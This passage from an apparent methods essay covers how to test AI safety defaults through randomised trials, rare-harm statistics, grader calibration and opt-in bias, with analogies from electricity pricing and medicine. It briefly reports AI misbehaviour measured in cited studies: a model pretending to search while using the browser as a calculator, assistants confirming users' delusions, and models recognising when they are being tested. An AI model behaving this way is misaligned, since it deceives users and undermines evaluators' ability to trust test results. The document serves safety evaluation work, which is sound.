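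Finally, one household's tariff must not affect another household's electricity use. This is plausible for a few thousand homes spread across a city, but a default reaches everyone. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that SMUD decided after the pilot to make time-of-use pricing the default for all customers. SMUD completed the change in May 2019. Fu, Novan and Smith (2024) studied it in *Do Time-of-Use Prices Deliver Energy Savings at the Right Time?* and found that total demand in the peak hours of summer working days fell by nearly 150,000 kWh per hour. That is about 0.28 kWh for each of SMUD's roughly 530,000 residential households, more than twice the 0.10 to 0.13 kWh that the experiment found for default time-of-use pricing.

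The comparison is rough because the later tariff had different prices and peak hours, and because Fu and colleagues had no control group. They compared total demand in one summer with the next, adjusting for temperature. They found no similar fall at weekends, when the higher prices did not apply, so the tariff probably caused most of the fall in demand. The experiment correctly predicted that a default would reduce demand, but was less accurate about how much.

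### From tariffs to safety settings

The same arithmetic applies to any setting that a developer turns on by default for one random group and offers as an option to another. The size of the gap between volunteers and passive users doesn't carry over, partly because a tariff works only if people respond to it. The closest parallel is a safety setting that relies on the user's attention, such as a warning or an approval prompt, which passive users may well respond to much less than volunteers do. A filter that blocks malicious web pages requires no effort from users, so its effect on the two groups would differ mainly because some users encounter more malicious pages than others, and passive users could gain more than volunteers.

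Harm is also much rarer than electricity use, which SMUD's meters recorded for every household every hour. In the earlier example of the hidden-instruction check, there would be 12 incidents per 10,000 sessions with the check optional and 10.5 with it on by default. If 846 users each had one session a day for a month, the developer would expect about 30 incidents in the first case and 27 in the second, and random variation could easily hide that difference. Users also get less feedback. A household that ignored the new prices could see the result on its next bill, but someone who ignores a security warning usually suffers no harm and learns nothing from it.

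Nobody was trying to defeat the tariff, but attackers may concentrate on a safeguard once it protects everybody. SMUD also kept its prices the same for both summers, which gave passive customers time to increase their response to critical-peak pricing by two thirds. AI developers change their software every month and often replace the underlying model within a year, so the version of a safeguard that the developer tested may no longer exist by the time passive users have adapted to it.

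## Measuring harm when it is rare and users choose their setting

A developer that randomises a default still has to decide what counts as harm and how to find it. The outcome it measures must be possible in both groups. For the check on hidden instructions, the developer could count sessions in which the assistant acted on such an instruction. The number of attacks blocked would not work as the outcome, because it is always zero for users without the safeguard.

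The measured rate of harm depends on how harm is defined. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had a language model check 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the assistant could distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The model found a severe risk to the user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, for example because the assistant had confirmed a delusion. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that a user had taken an action they regretted appeared in 0.018%. Warning signs such as a confirmed delusion are usually more common than the harm itself and therefore easier to measure, but a setting can reduce them without reducing the harm. The developer should choose the definition before seeing any results, so that it can't pick whichever one favours the setting.

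### Pilots with no incidents

Suppose that 1,000 users try a setting for a month and none of them has an incident (the numbers in this example are invented). If each user independently has a probability p of an incident during the month, the chance that all n users avoid one is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, the pilot would have had at least one incident more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

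p ≈ 3/n

If a pilot of n users turns up no cases of harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 users the limit is 0.3%, so a pilot with no observed harm is compatible with up to about 3,000 affected users in a million.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) apply the same arithmetic to OpenAI's models. A failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 responses.

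The limit applies only to people like those in the pilot, so if all 1,000 users were active joiners, it doesn't cover passive users. It also covers only the length of the pilot. If the risk stays constant, a limit of 0.3% for one month becomes about 3.5% for a year. Finally, the limit is valid only if the developer would have noticed every incident. If the developer notices only half, the one-month limit doubles to 0.6%.

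An upper limit is also a poor estimate of the rate. Suppose the old default harms 500 users in a million each month. Comparing that rate with the pilot's limit of 3,000 would make the new setting look six times as dangerous, although a pilot of the old default would also have had no incidents about 61% of the time. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing options with the rule of three can mix methods in this way and make the assessment incoherent.

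One alternative is to adjust the count slightly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) adds half an incident to the count and one observation to the sample, which would give about 500 incidents per million for the clean pilot. Another common convention adds one incident and two observations, and gives about 1,000. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) object in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that such conventions can give conflicting advice, and recommend starting from what is already known. For a new setting, that could be the incident rate under a similar one.

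Finding a kind of harm that nobody was looking for takes more data than finding one named in advance. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new types of misbehaviour, and assumed that their automated audit would notice any type that occurred at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new types, they could rule out only those with a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000. For a single type named in advance, with a perfect detector, the rule of three would have given a limit of 0.4 per 100,000.

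### Many sessions from a few users

The rule of three requires independent observations, but one person's sessions resemble each other because that person gives the assistant similar tasks and the same access. If the 1,000 users had 100 sessions each, the developer therefore couldn't just divide 3 by 100,000 and claim a limit of 3 incidents per 100,000 sessions. If harm depended entirely on whether the user had connected a work inbox, each user's other 99 sessions would add no information, and n would still be 1,000.

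Most cases fall somewhere in between. If every user has m sessions, and ρ (from 0 to 1) measures how alike one user's sessions are, the number of sessions should be divided by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 100 sessions each and a ρ of only 0.05, the divisor is about 6. The 100,000 sessions then carry as much information as about 17,000 independent ones, and the limit rises from 3 to 18 per 100,000.

The loss is greater when a few users supply most of the sessions, as enthusiastic volunteers may. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), a study of harm caused by AI agents as they recover from errors, had a similar imbalance. One configuration of one model produced 77 of its 143 confirmed episodes, so the overall figures depend heavily on that configuration.

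One remedy is to count affected users instead of harmful sessions. Another is to keep the session count but calculate its margin of error by repeatedly drawing whole users at random, each with all of their sessions. This follows *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), which resamples the units that match the design of the evaluation. Those units are users when a developer assigns settings to users.

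### When most blocks are mistakes

Even an accurate safeguard can be wrong most of the times it blocks an action. The table shows how a hypothetical safeguard with a catch rate of 90% and a false block rate of 0.4% would perform over a million actions.

| | 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous | 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 900 | 90 |
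| Harmless actions blocked | 3,996 | 4,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 18% | 2% |

The number of false blocks stays almost constant because nearly all actions are harmless in both cases. Someone whose agent takes 200 actions a day would see about one block a day either way. A block would be correct about once every six days in the first case and about once every eight weeks in the second.

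After forty wrong blocks in a row, a user is likely to trust the safeguard less, and may override the next block without reading it or switch the safeguard off. Suppose a third of users switch it off and they face the same risks as everyone else. The safeguard then stops only 60% of dangerous actions across all users. A weaker safeguard that catches 70% when on would stop more, about 67%, if only 5% of users switched it off. A trial limited to people who kept the setting on would miss this and make the first safeguard look better.

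Opt-in trials can overstate how often a safeguard's blocks would be correct for passive users, who keep the default setting, because people who ask for a safeguard may do riskier work. If 1 in 1,000 of the joiners' actions is dangerous, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the passive users' actions, then with the same software 18% of blocks will be correct for joiners and 2% for passive users. To raise the passive users' figure to 18%, the developer would have to cut the false block rate tenfold, from 0.4% to 0.04%.

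Differences of this size occur in real traffic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe risks to users' beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. If a filter for such conversations had the catch and false block rates above, about 95% of its blocks would be correct in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 70% in those about software development.

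### Changes in the catch rate

These calculations hold the catch rate at 90%, but that rate can also change. For example, a cancer test that finds most advanced tumours may miss many small ones, so it detects a smaller share of cancers in a screening programme than among patients with symptoms. Doctors call this the spectrum effect. It differs from the base-rate problem, in which the test performs equally well everywhere and only the number of cases changes.

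Suppose a safeguard catches 98% of blatant dangers, such as a command to delete a whole disk, and 50% of subtle ones, such as sending a file to an address that looks almost right. If five in six of the dangerous actions among joiners are blatant, the catch rate in the trial will be 90%. If only one in three are blatant among passive users, the catch rate for them will be 66%. The false block rate can change in the same way, since a system administrator deletes far more files for good reasons than a student does.

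Fiedler's results suggest that AI graders have a similar problem. He had a model grade two smaller models' answers to the same biology exam questions, and scored the grader from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers and 0.09 when grading the other's. On mathematics the gap was smaller, 0.52 against 0.40. The results show that a grader's accuracy can depend on which model it is grading, though they come from exam answers rather than dangerous actions.

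A safeguard can cause such a change. If it stops blatant attacks but lets subtle ones through, the remaining harm is harder for a grader to find. The grader then misses a larger share of the harm with the safeguard on than with it off, which makes the safeguard look better than it is.

### Harm per flagged session and per session

Because harm is rare, reviewers usually read only flagged sessions. Dividing the harm found by the number of flagged sessions can make the more harmful of two settings look safer.

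Suppose setting A has 100,000 sessions. The filter flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers find that 60 are harmful. Setting B also has 100,000 sessions, with 3,000 flagged and 72 harmful. B is worse, with 7.2 harmful sessions per 10,000 against 6.0 for A. It looks safer per flagged session, at 2.4% harmful against 6%, only because the filter flagged many more harmless sessions under B.

Choosing a default requires the rate of harm across all sessions of everyone assigned the setting, including people who switched it off. If the setting could change how much people use the assistant, harm per user over a fixed period is a better measure. For example, false blocks might make people abandon a task and start again. If this doubled every user's sessions but left their number of incidents unchanged, harm per session would halve even though users were no better off.

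The right denominator does not correct for harm the filter missed. If the filter flagged half of the harmful sessions under A and 90% of those under B, the true counts would be 120 and 80, and B would be safer after all. Reviewers therefore also need to read a random sample of unflagged sessions from each setting. The sample must be large. By the rule of three, finding no harm in 1,000 unflagged sessions is still consistent with up to 30 harmful ones per 10,000, more than four times the rate found under either setting.

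The data for the two settings should also come from the same weeks. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

### What each measure misses

Developers have five main sources of evidence about harm.

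| Measure | What it misses | How it can mislead when two settings are compared |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Harm that nobody notices or traces to the assistant | Attentive users report a larger share of their incidents |
| Model-graded transcripts | Harm after the session ends, and sessions the developer may not read | The grader may be more accurate under one setting |
| Planted test cases | Dangers the testers did not think of, and how often real ones occur | A setting may do well on the tests and badly on ordinary work |
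| User complaints and ratings | Harm that users do not recognise or do not mind | A strict setting attracts complaints about its blocks |
| Approval rates | Whether the approved actions were safe | Careless users approve nearly everything, and some settings ask for fewer approvals |

Incident reports are the closest measure of harm, but groups can differ in how often they report incidents. If joiners report 60% of their incidents and passive users report 20%, harm that is equally common in both groups will look three times as common among joiners.

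User ratings are a poor substitute for measuring harm. Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk to the user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had already acted on the assistant's advice in a way that conflicted with their values, and these users often showed signs of regret. A low complaint rate is therefore weak evidence that users aren't being harmed in ways they don't notice at the time.

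Approval rates have a similar weakness. A programmer who approves 99% of an agent's actions may have read them all and found them safe, or may have read none of them.

Planted test cases avoid the problem of rarity. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer would need about half a million real actions to see 500 dangerous ones, but testers can write 500 in advance and count how many the safeguard stops. Researchers have tested Claude Code's auto mode with planted commands. However, models can often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled about 99% or more of the transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5% of those from real ChatGPT traffic.

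Results on difficult cases also may not track results in ordinary use. OpenAI keeps a set of prompts that have caused misbehaviour. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to the prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real traffic fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 responses. The real rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and results on the difficult prompts matched the direction of the change in only seven of them.

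Williams and colleagues did better with a representative sample. They took real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next response and graded it. This correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases, but some predictions of the rate itself were far off. In the worst case, they predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual figure was 35. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. A developer could test a content filter this way. The method is less suited to a warning or an approval prompt, because the user's messages are fixed and can't reflect a reaction to the new setting.

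Graded transcripts also cover only some users. The ChatGPT sample left out people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data, as well as temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Sheahan and Carroll tested how well volunteers' chats can stand in for ordinary traffic, using WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their conversations. When newer models answered these conversations, the rates of misbehaviour were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. For the types of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other types. Some of the error may come from the age of the data rather than from volunteering. Still, the result suggests that volunteers' chats are a weak guide to harm from agents, and even a threefold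 error would hide a modest improvement from a new default.

Even a complete transcript may leave out what makes advice harmful. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses a seven-point scale to rate how likely a response is to harm a particular user. Advice to take on a large debt gets the top score if the user has no income. A grader that does not know the user's income cannot tell whether the advice deserves that score, and joiners and passive users may differ in income and similar circumstances.

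For most defaults, graded transcripts with human confirmation are the most practical main outcome, because they cover both settings and have a clear denominator. Planted cases can measure the catch rate for known dangers, and incident reports can reveal harm that happened outside the transcript.

### Checking a model grader against human labels

To check a grader, people label a random sample of sessions without seeing its verdicts. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the grader's detection rate (the share of harmful sessions that it labels harmful) and its false alarm rate (the share of harmless sessions that it labels harmful). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these to correct the raw count. In the terms used here, their formula is

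true rate = (raw rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The hidden-instruction check example had 12 incidents per 10,000 sessions with the check optional and 10.5 with it on by default. Suppose the grader detects 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It will label about 61 sessions per 10,000 harmful in the first case and 59 in the second. The raw count is about five times the true count, and a 12.5% reduction looks like a 2% reduction.

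The formula recovers the true figures if both error rates are exactly right. But if human reviewers estimate the false alarm rate at 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the corrected estimate for the optional setting falls from 12 per 10,000 to less than 1. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, which may be precise enough for a common failure. Here, people would have to label more than 600,000 harmless sessions to reduce the standard error due to the false alarm rate to 1 incident per 10,000 sessions.

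It takes less work to use the grader as a filter and have people read every session it flags. In a million sessions with the check optional, they would read about 6,100 and confirm 1,080 of the 1,200 incidents. With the check on by default, they would confirm 945 of 1,050. Confirmed incidents again fall by 12.5%, because the readers remove the false alarms and the grader misses the same share of incidents under both settings.

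That share may differ between settings, so the developer has to check the grader separately under each. Lee and colleagues show that one set of human labels can serve for different data if the grader's verdict depends only on whether the item is truly good or bad. Fiedler gives a biology example in which the verdict also depends on something else, and correcting both models' scores with labels from only one of them gave a confident result that the better model was worse. In the example above, if the grader found 90% of incidents with the check optional but only 80% with it on by default, the confirmed count would fall by 22%, and the new default would look almost twice as effective as it is.

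The people who label sessions should not know which setting each one came from, and at least two should label each session so that the developer can see how often they disagree. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* acknowledges that its annotator knew the condition for one group of cases. In its pilot, a second AI annotator agreed with the first on only 11 of 16 cases.

Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of their grader's ratings were within one level of the human rating, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. A grader could meet that standard while rating every severe case as moderate, and the count of severe cases would then be zero. A developer should therefore report how often the grader agrees with the human labels on the exact outcome used to judge the default.

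## Designs that test the default directly

A developer can test a default directly by randomly choosing which users have the setting, which can opt into it, or which are prompted to switch it on. These designs differ in whose response they measure and how many users they need.

### The three-arm trial

The most informative design compares three versions of a product: one without the setting, one with the setting as an option, and one with the setting on by default and a switch to turn it off. A developer would run it like this:

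1. List all the users who would receive the new default, before inviting or informing anyone.
2. Assign each user at random to one of the three arms, for every session and on every device.
3. Start all the arms in the same week with the same model, and describe the setting in the same words wherever it is available.
4. Record who has the setting on, and look for harmful sessions equally hard in every arm.
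5. Compare whole arms. People who switch the setting off stay in the count for their original arm.

Suppose the trial gives these results (the numbers are invented).

| Arm | Users with the setting on | Harmful sessions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No access | 0% | 50 |
| Optional | 20% | 46 |
| On by default | 95% | 37 |

The optional arm has 4 fewer harmful sessions per 10,000 than the arm without access. Only the 20% of users who switched the setting on can have caused that difference, so the effect on active joiners is −4 / 0.20 = −20 per 10,000. The default arm has 9 fewer than the optional arm. Take-up is 75 percentage points higher in the default arm, and the additional users are all passive, so the effect on passive users is −9 / 0.75 = −12 per 10,000.

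A developer with only the first two arms might have assumed that everyone who kept the default would benefit as much as the joiners did. It would then have forecast 50 − 0.95 × 20 = 31 harmful sessions per 10,000, but the default gives 37. It would also have expected that changing the setting from optional to default would prevent 15 harmful sessions per 10,000, but the change prevents 9.

Researchers can work out more if they have records of who had the setting on. Suppose the rate is 20 among people who switched it on in the optional arm, and 60 among people who switched it off in the default arm. The rest of the optional arm, made up of passive users and leavers, then has a rate of (46 − 0.20 × 20) / 0.80 = 52.5. Since the leavers' rate is 60, the passive users' rate without the setting must be 52. The same kind of subtraction gives the remaining values in the table.

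| Group | Share of users | Harmful sessions per 10,000 without the setting | With the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active joiners | 20% | 40 | 20 |
| Passive users | 75% | 52 | 40 |
| Active leavers | 5% | 60 | Unknown |

The setting halves harm among joiners and cuts it by about a quarter among passive users, who started at higher risk. Comparing people with and without the setting within the optional arm would have given a difference of 32.5 instead of the true 20.

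If the setting is already available as an option, the developer can decide on the default without the no-access arm, because the decision depends on the difference between 46 and 37. The no-access arm shows how far the opt-in results would have misled the developer, which may help the developer judge the next setting. But the arm also takes a protection away from people who would have used it, which is hard to justify after release and easier before, when nobody has the setting.

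The no-access arm also has to have no other way of getting access. *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* discusses a trial of bowel cancer screening in which the control group could not get the screening, so everyone screened in the invited group was screened because of the invitation. Users of an AI assistant can get around their assignment more easily, by opening a second account.

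Two other problems can arise even if nobody crosses over. A notice about the setting might change the behaviour of people who decline it, as with the letters in Sacramento. And if false blocks drive careless users to a competitor, the harm rate in the default arm will fall because those users have left. The developer should therefore report how many people in each arm stopped using the product, and calculate harm per user originally assigned as well as per session.

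### Prompting a random group to opt in

A developer that doesn't want to impose a default can leave the setting optional and prompt a random half of users to switch it on. It then compares harm among everyone who got the prompt with harm among everyone who didn't, and divides the difference by the difference in take-up between the two groups. The result is the average effect of the setting on people who switch it on because of the prompt.

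In the example, suppose a pop-up raises take-up from 20% to 35% and lowers harm from 46 to 43.6 per 10,000 sessions. The effect on the extra 15% of users, who are passive but unusually responsive, is −2.4 / 0.15 = −16. If the average effect on all passive users is −12, the effect on the 60% who ignored the pop-up must be −11. A developer that applied −16 to all passive users would forecast 34 harmful sessions per 10,000 under the default. The true figure is 37, so this forecast is too optimistic, though closer than the 31 the developer would forecast from joiners.

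This design is easy to defend, because nobody loses a choice. Its main weaknesses are that the prompt may change behaviour directly and that a weak prompt moves few people. In *How to Examine External Validity Within an Experiment*, an introduction to methods for judging whether a result holds for other people or policies, Kowalski (2018) suggests testing a range of incentives instead of one. A developer could randomly assign users to a small banner, a full-screen prompt or a prompt with a month's free subscription. If the setting's effect shrinks as stronger prompts bring in users who are more reluctant, it is probably smaller still among people whom no prompt would persuade, who would get the setting only by default.

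### Trials that let some users choose

Some people refuse to join a trial if chance will decide what they get, as METR found with programmers who would not work without AI. Patient-preference designs, which come from medicine, keep such people in the study. In the simplest version, researchers ask everyone what they want, give it to those with a firm preference and randomise the rest.

For a safety setting, the randomised part would cover people who don't mind either way. Many passive users belong in this group, but some who would have kept any default without noticing it may form a preference when asked for one. The people who chose for themselves are still useful for measuring how many users have firm preferences and how much harm those users experience. But comparing those who chose the setting with those who rejected it has the same selection bias as any comparison of switchers with non-switchers.

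A stronger version randomises twice. Users are first randomly assigned to have a choice of setting or not. Those without a choice are then randomly assigned to have the setting permanently on or permanently off. In the example, the rate would be 50 with the setting permanently off and 46 with a free choice. Suppose it is 36.8 with the setting permanently on. The effect on joiners is again −20, and the effect on everyone else is (36.8 − 46) / 0.80 = −11.5.

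That −11.5 is an average over passive users and leavers, so it differs from the −12 for passive users alone. The difference is small because only 5% are leavers, but it could be large for a setting that a third of users reject. The design is right for a setting that will be compulsory. For a default that people can switch off, Kowalski warns against forcing everyone to comply, because the experiment then no longer resembles the policy.

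### Learning from people who depart from their assignment

In many experiments, some people who are offered a treatment turn it down, and some who are not offered it get it anyway. Kowalski shows how to use these cases, which analysts often treat as a nuisance, to test whether an effect extends to people whose treatment did not depend on the offer.

Her main example is an invented health insurer with a wellness plan that repays gym fees. At a pilot site, 25% of customers chose the plan. The accounts suggest that it lowers the insurer's costs, and the insurer is considering enrolling everyone. It first posts a brochure about the plan to a random group of customers. In that group, 60% enrol and the average monthly cost is $442.00, compared with 25% and $459.50 among the others. The brochure therefore saves $17.50 a month per customer who was sent it. Because it raised enrolment by 35 percentage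 points, the plan saves 17.50 / 0.35 = $50 a month for each customer whom the brochure persuaded to enrol.

This estimate leaves out the 25% who enrol without a brochure and the 40% who refuse even with one. The insurer can still work out part of what these two groups cost.

| Customers | Share | Monthly cost on the wellness plan | Monthly cost on the traditional plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol without a brochure | 25% | $452 | Unknown |
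| Enrol only with a brochure | 35% | $380 | $430 |
| Refuse even with a brochure | 40% | Unknown | $490 |

Customers who refused cost $60 more on the traditional plan than those whom the brochure persuaded. Both figures are costs on the traditional plan, so the wellness plan can't explain the gap. The gap reflects selection, since less willing customers were more expensive to begin with.

If the pattern holds across all three groups, so that costs on the traditional plan never fall as willingness declines, the keenest customers would cost at most $430 a month on that plan. They cost $452 on the wellness plan, so the wellness plan would raise their costs by at least $22 a month. Kowalski attributes this to the insurer now paying for a gym that these customers were already paying for themselves. The pilot therefore lost money on its volunteers, although the plan saves money on the customers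 whom the brochure persuaded.

Estimating the effect on people who refused requires further assuming that the plan's effect on costs also either only rises or only falls as willingness declines. The plan would then save at least $50 a month on them. Measurements from before the experiment can make such assumptions more or less plausible. In the example, average body mass index rises from 21.6 among the most willing customers to 24.4 and then 28.6 among the least willing, whose health therefore has the most room to improve.

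Kowalski also applied the method to the Canadian National Breast Screening Study, in which 19% of women in the control arm and 95% in the screening arm had mammograms (Kowalski's slides, 2019). In *Behavior within a Clinical Trial and Implications for Mammography Guidelines* (2018), she found that the women most likely to have mammograms were healthier and of higher socioeconomic status. They also had at least 3.5 times the level of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms.

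A developer that has compared only an optional and a default version could use the method to estimate the setting's effect on joiners, whom it never observes without the setting. In the three-arm example, the rate of harmful sessions without the setting is 52 per 10,000 among passive users and 60 among leavers. If this rate never falls as users become less willing to use the setting, it is at most 52 among joiners. Their rate with the setting is 20, so the setting prevents at most 32 harmful sessions per 10,000 among them, but this bound is too loose to be much use. Assuming that the rate without the setting rises in a straight line as willingness declines gives an estimate of 22.5 prevented, near the true 20, but only because the invented rates happen to lie close to a straight line.

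The method can also show when a default should not become a mandate. In another of Kowalski's invented examples, a hospital randomises whether the default for hip replacement is surgery with or without an overnight stay, and patients may switch. Going home the same day lowers the rate of later hip fractures by 5 percentage points among patients who follow whichever default they are given. Linear extrapolation suggests that it would raise the rate by about 1.6 points among patients who insist on staying overnight. The hospital would miss this if it only checked subgroups by age, sex and level of illness. Same-day surgery looks beneficial in all of them because each estimate also covers only patients who follow the default.

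### Randomising whole organisations

On a company plan, an administrator often sets the default for everyone. Colleagues can also benefit from one another's settings. If the setting leads one programmer's agent to keep a malicious file out of the shared code, colleagues without the setting are safer too, and comparing the two groups would understate the benefit. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run "human uplift studies", which test how access to AI changes what people can do. These practitioners considered such spillovers a particular risk in workplaces, classrooms and laboratories.

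A developer can measure the effects of spillovers between colleagues by randomising organisations instead of people. It pairs organisations of similar size and type, randomly gives one of each pair the new default, and compares harm across all their users. An organisation stays in the comparison even if its administrator reverses the default, so the result depends on how both administrators and users react. The result doesn't include spillovers between companies, and it may be a poor guide to how the default affects people with personal accounts.

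This design requires a much larger trial, because colleagues do similar work and get similar results. The earlier correction for many sessions from one user applies here too, with m now the number of users in each organisation and ρ the similarity of their results. With 200 users each and a ρ of 0.02, the divisor is about 5, so 100 organisations with 20,000 users provide as much information as about 4,000 independent users. Adding users to the same 100 organisations could never raise that figure above 5,000, so the developer needs more organisations. If one customer supplies half the users, the trial's result may depend mostly on what happens at that customer.

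### How many users a trial needs

Low take-up means a trial needs more people. If 20% of one arm use a setting and nobody in the other does, the difference between the arms is only a fifth of the effect on those who use it. The required sample is proportional to one over the square of that difference, so the trial needs 1 / 0.20² = 25 times as many people as it would with full take-up. At 95% take-up it needs only 1.1 times as many. In the World Bank's *Power Calculations 101*, the economist David McKenzie gives the example of a business training trial that aims to detect a 10% rise in profits. It needs about 2,100 firms in the training group if they all attend, and about 8,400 if half of them do.

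The next table shows how many sessions each arm needs in the safety setting example for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The numbers come from the usual formula for comparing two rates and assume that all sessions are independent.

| Comparison | Harmful sessions per 10,000 | Difference in take-up | Sessions needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers without and with the setting | 40 and 20 | 100 points | 12,000 |
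| No access and default | 50 and 37 | 95 points | 40,000 |
| Optional and default | 46 and 37 | 75 points | 80,000 |
| No access and optional | 50 and 46 | 20 points | 470,000 |
| Optional without and with a prompt | 46 and 43.6 | 15 points | 1,200,000 |

A trial among volunteers is by far the cheapest, which helps to explain its appeal, but it measures only the effect on people who join. One option McKenzie suggests when a trial is costly is to advertise a programme widely and randomise only among those who apply. That makes sense for a training course that will always be voluntary, but it would bring back the selection problem in a trial of a default.

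Sessions in a real trial are not independent. If each user has 100 sessions, and they are as similar to each other as in the earlier calculation (ρ = 0.05), the comparison of optional and default needs about six times as many sessions, or roughly 4,800 users in each arm. A trial of a widely used assistant could easily include that many. A trial using a prompt would need more than 70,000 users in each arm.

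According to the square rule, comparing no access with the optional version should take about 23 times as many sessions as comparing no access with the default. In the table it takes only 12 times as many, mainly because joiners benefit more than the average user. McKenzie discusses this exception to the rule in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*. In one of his calculations, halving take-up reduces the chance of detecting an effect from 99.7% to 64.7% if take-up is unrelated to benefit, but only to 90.4% if the people who gain most are always the first to join. But if the users who most need a safeguard are the least likely to switch it on, an optional arm will need an even larger sample than the rule suggests.

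A developer can run a trial with fewer users by making the groups different sizes. Fowlie and colleagues explain that the electricity company in Sacramento expected few households to opt in, so it generally made the groups it invited to opt in larger than the groups it enrolled by default.

### Choosing whom to include

The sample should come from everyone who would get the default, including people who rarely use the assistant. New and existing users should be handled separately. Existing users may already have chosen a setting, which a new default normally should not override. New users have no earlier setting, so randomising them gives a cleaner comparison, but the result is weaker evidence about people with years of habits.

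Studies with outside participants rarely come close to this. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Most recruited whoever was easy to reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. One practitioner who studied legal work used law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Those studying misuse had to find stand-ins for attackers, who don't volunteer. A developer testing a default on its own users avoids most of these problems, but it still can't identify the attackers in its sample and may miss a rare type of user by chance.

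The results can also go out of date. One practitioner thought a complete novice would gain little from AI but might do much better after six months of learning to use it. Another, who was preparing a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that a public model had started refusing more requests under the same name. If such a change reaches both arms at once, the comparison is still fair but averages over two products. If it reaches only one arm, it can be mistaken for an effect of the setting. The practitioners suggested fixing the model version during the study and making sure each arm has a similar mix of experienced and inexperienced users. A developer controls its own versions, so it can do both.

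Developers may have run randomised tests of safety defaults that outsiders cannot see. Three of the 16 studies were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Only one of the practitioners worked at an AI company, despite repeated invitations to others.

### Requiring consent to the study

If a developer randomises only users who have agreed to a study, it reintroduces the selection that random assignment was meant to remove. Fowlie and colleagues describe a small electricity experiment in Los Alamos that recruited volunteers and then randomised the default among them. Of those who could opt in to the new tariff, 64% did, compared with 2% to 10% in typical programmes. The volunteers were also insured against higher bills, which may explain part of the difference.

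Differences between people who agree to a study and those who don't could also make a useful safety default look unnecessary. Suppose the participants in a study of the example setting are 64% joiners, 33% passive users and 3% leavers. Most of them would have switched the setting on anyway, so moving from optional to default would prevent only 0.33 × 12 ≈ 4 harmful sessions per 10,000, compared with 9 in the whole population.

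Some medical researchers avoid this by randomising first. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* is the protocol for an American trial that randomly assigned all eligible patients without asking them beforehand. The researchers argued that a trial limited to people who had agreed to receive outreach would have questionable validity. Review boards at all three participating health systems approved the plan, and the trial had enrolled about 4,000 people by July 2016.

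Opt-out consent is a compromise in which researchers tell people about the study and include those who don't object. In *Opt-out as an acceptable method of obtaining consent in medical research*, 83.4% of patients took part and 14.5% opted out. The two groups were similar in age, sex and a laboratory result, but the researchers had no other data on those who opted out and couldn't be sure that every patient had seen the notice. A developer using this method should distinguish people who refuse the study from those who only switch the setting off. The first group should leave before randomisation, so that they can't unbalance the arms, but the second have to stay in the data, because the default's effect depends partly on how many people switch it off.

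### Whether to randomise without individual consent

The main argument for randomising a safety default without asking each user is that the developer could impose the same default on everybody without asking. A trial exposes fewer people to a possible mistake and makes the mistake easier to notice. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* makes a similar case for low-risk trials of treatments already in common use. Where doctors choose between treatments arbitrarily, a trial makes the choice random instead, so researchers can learn something from it.

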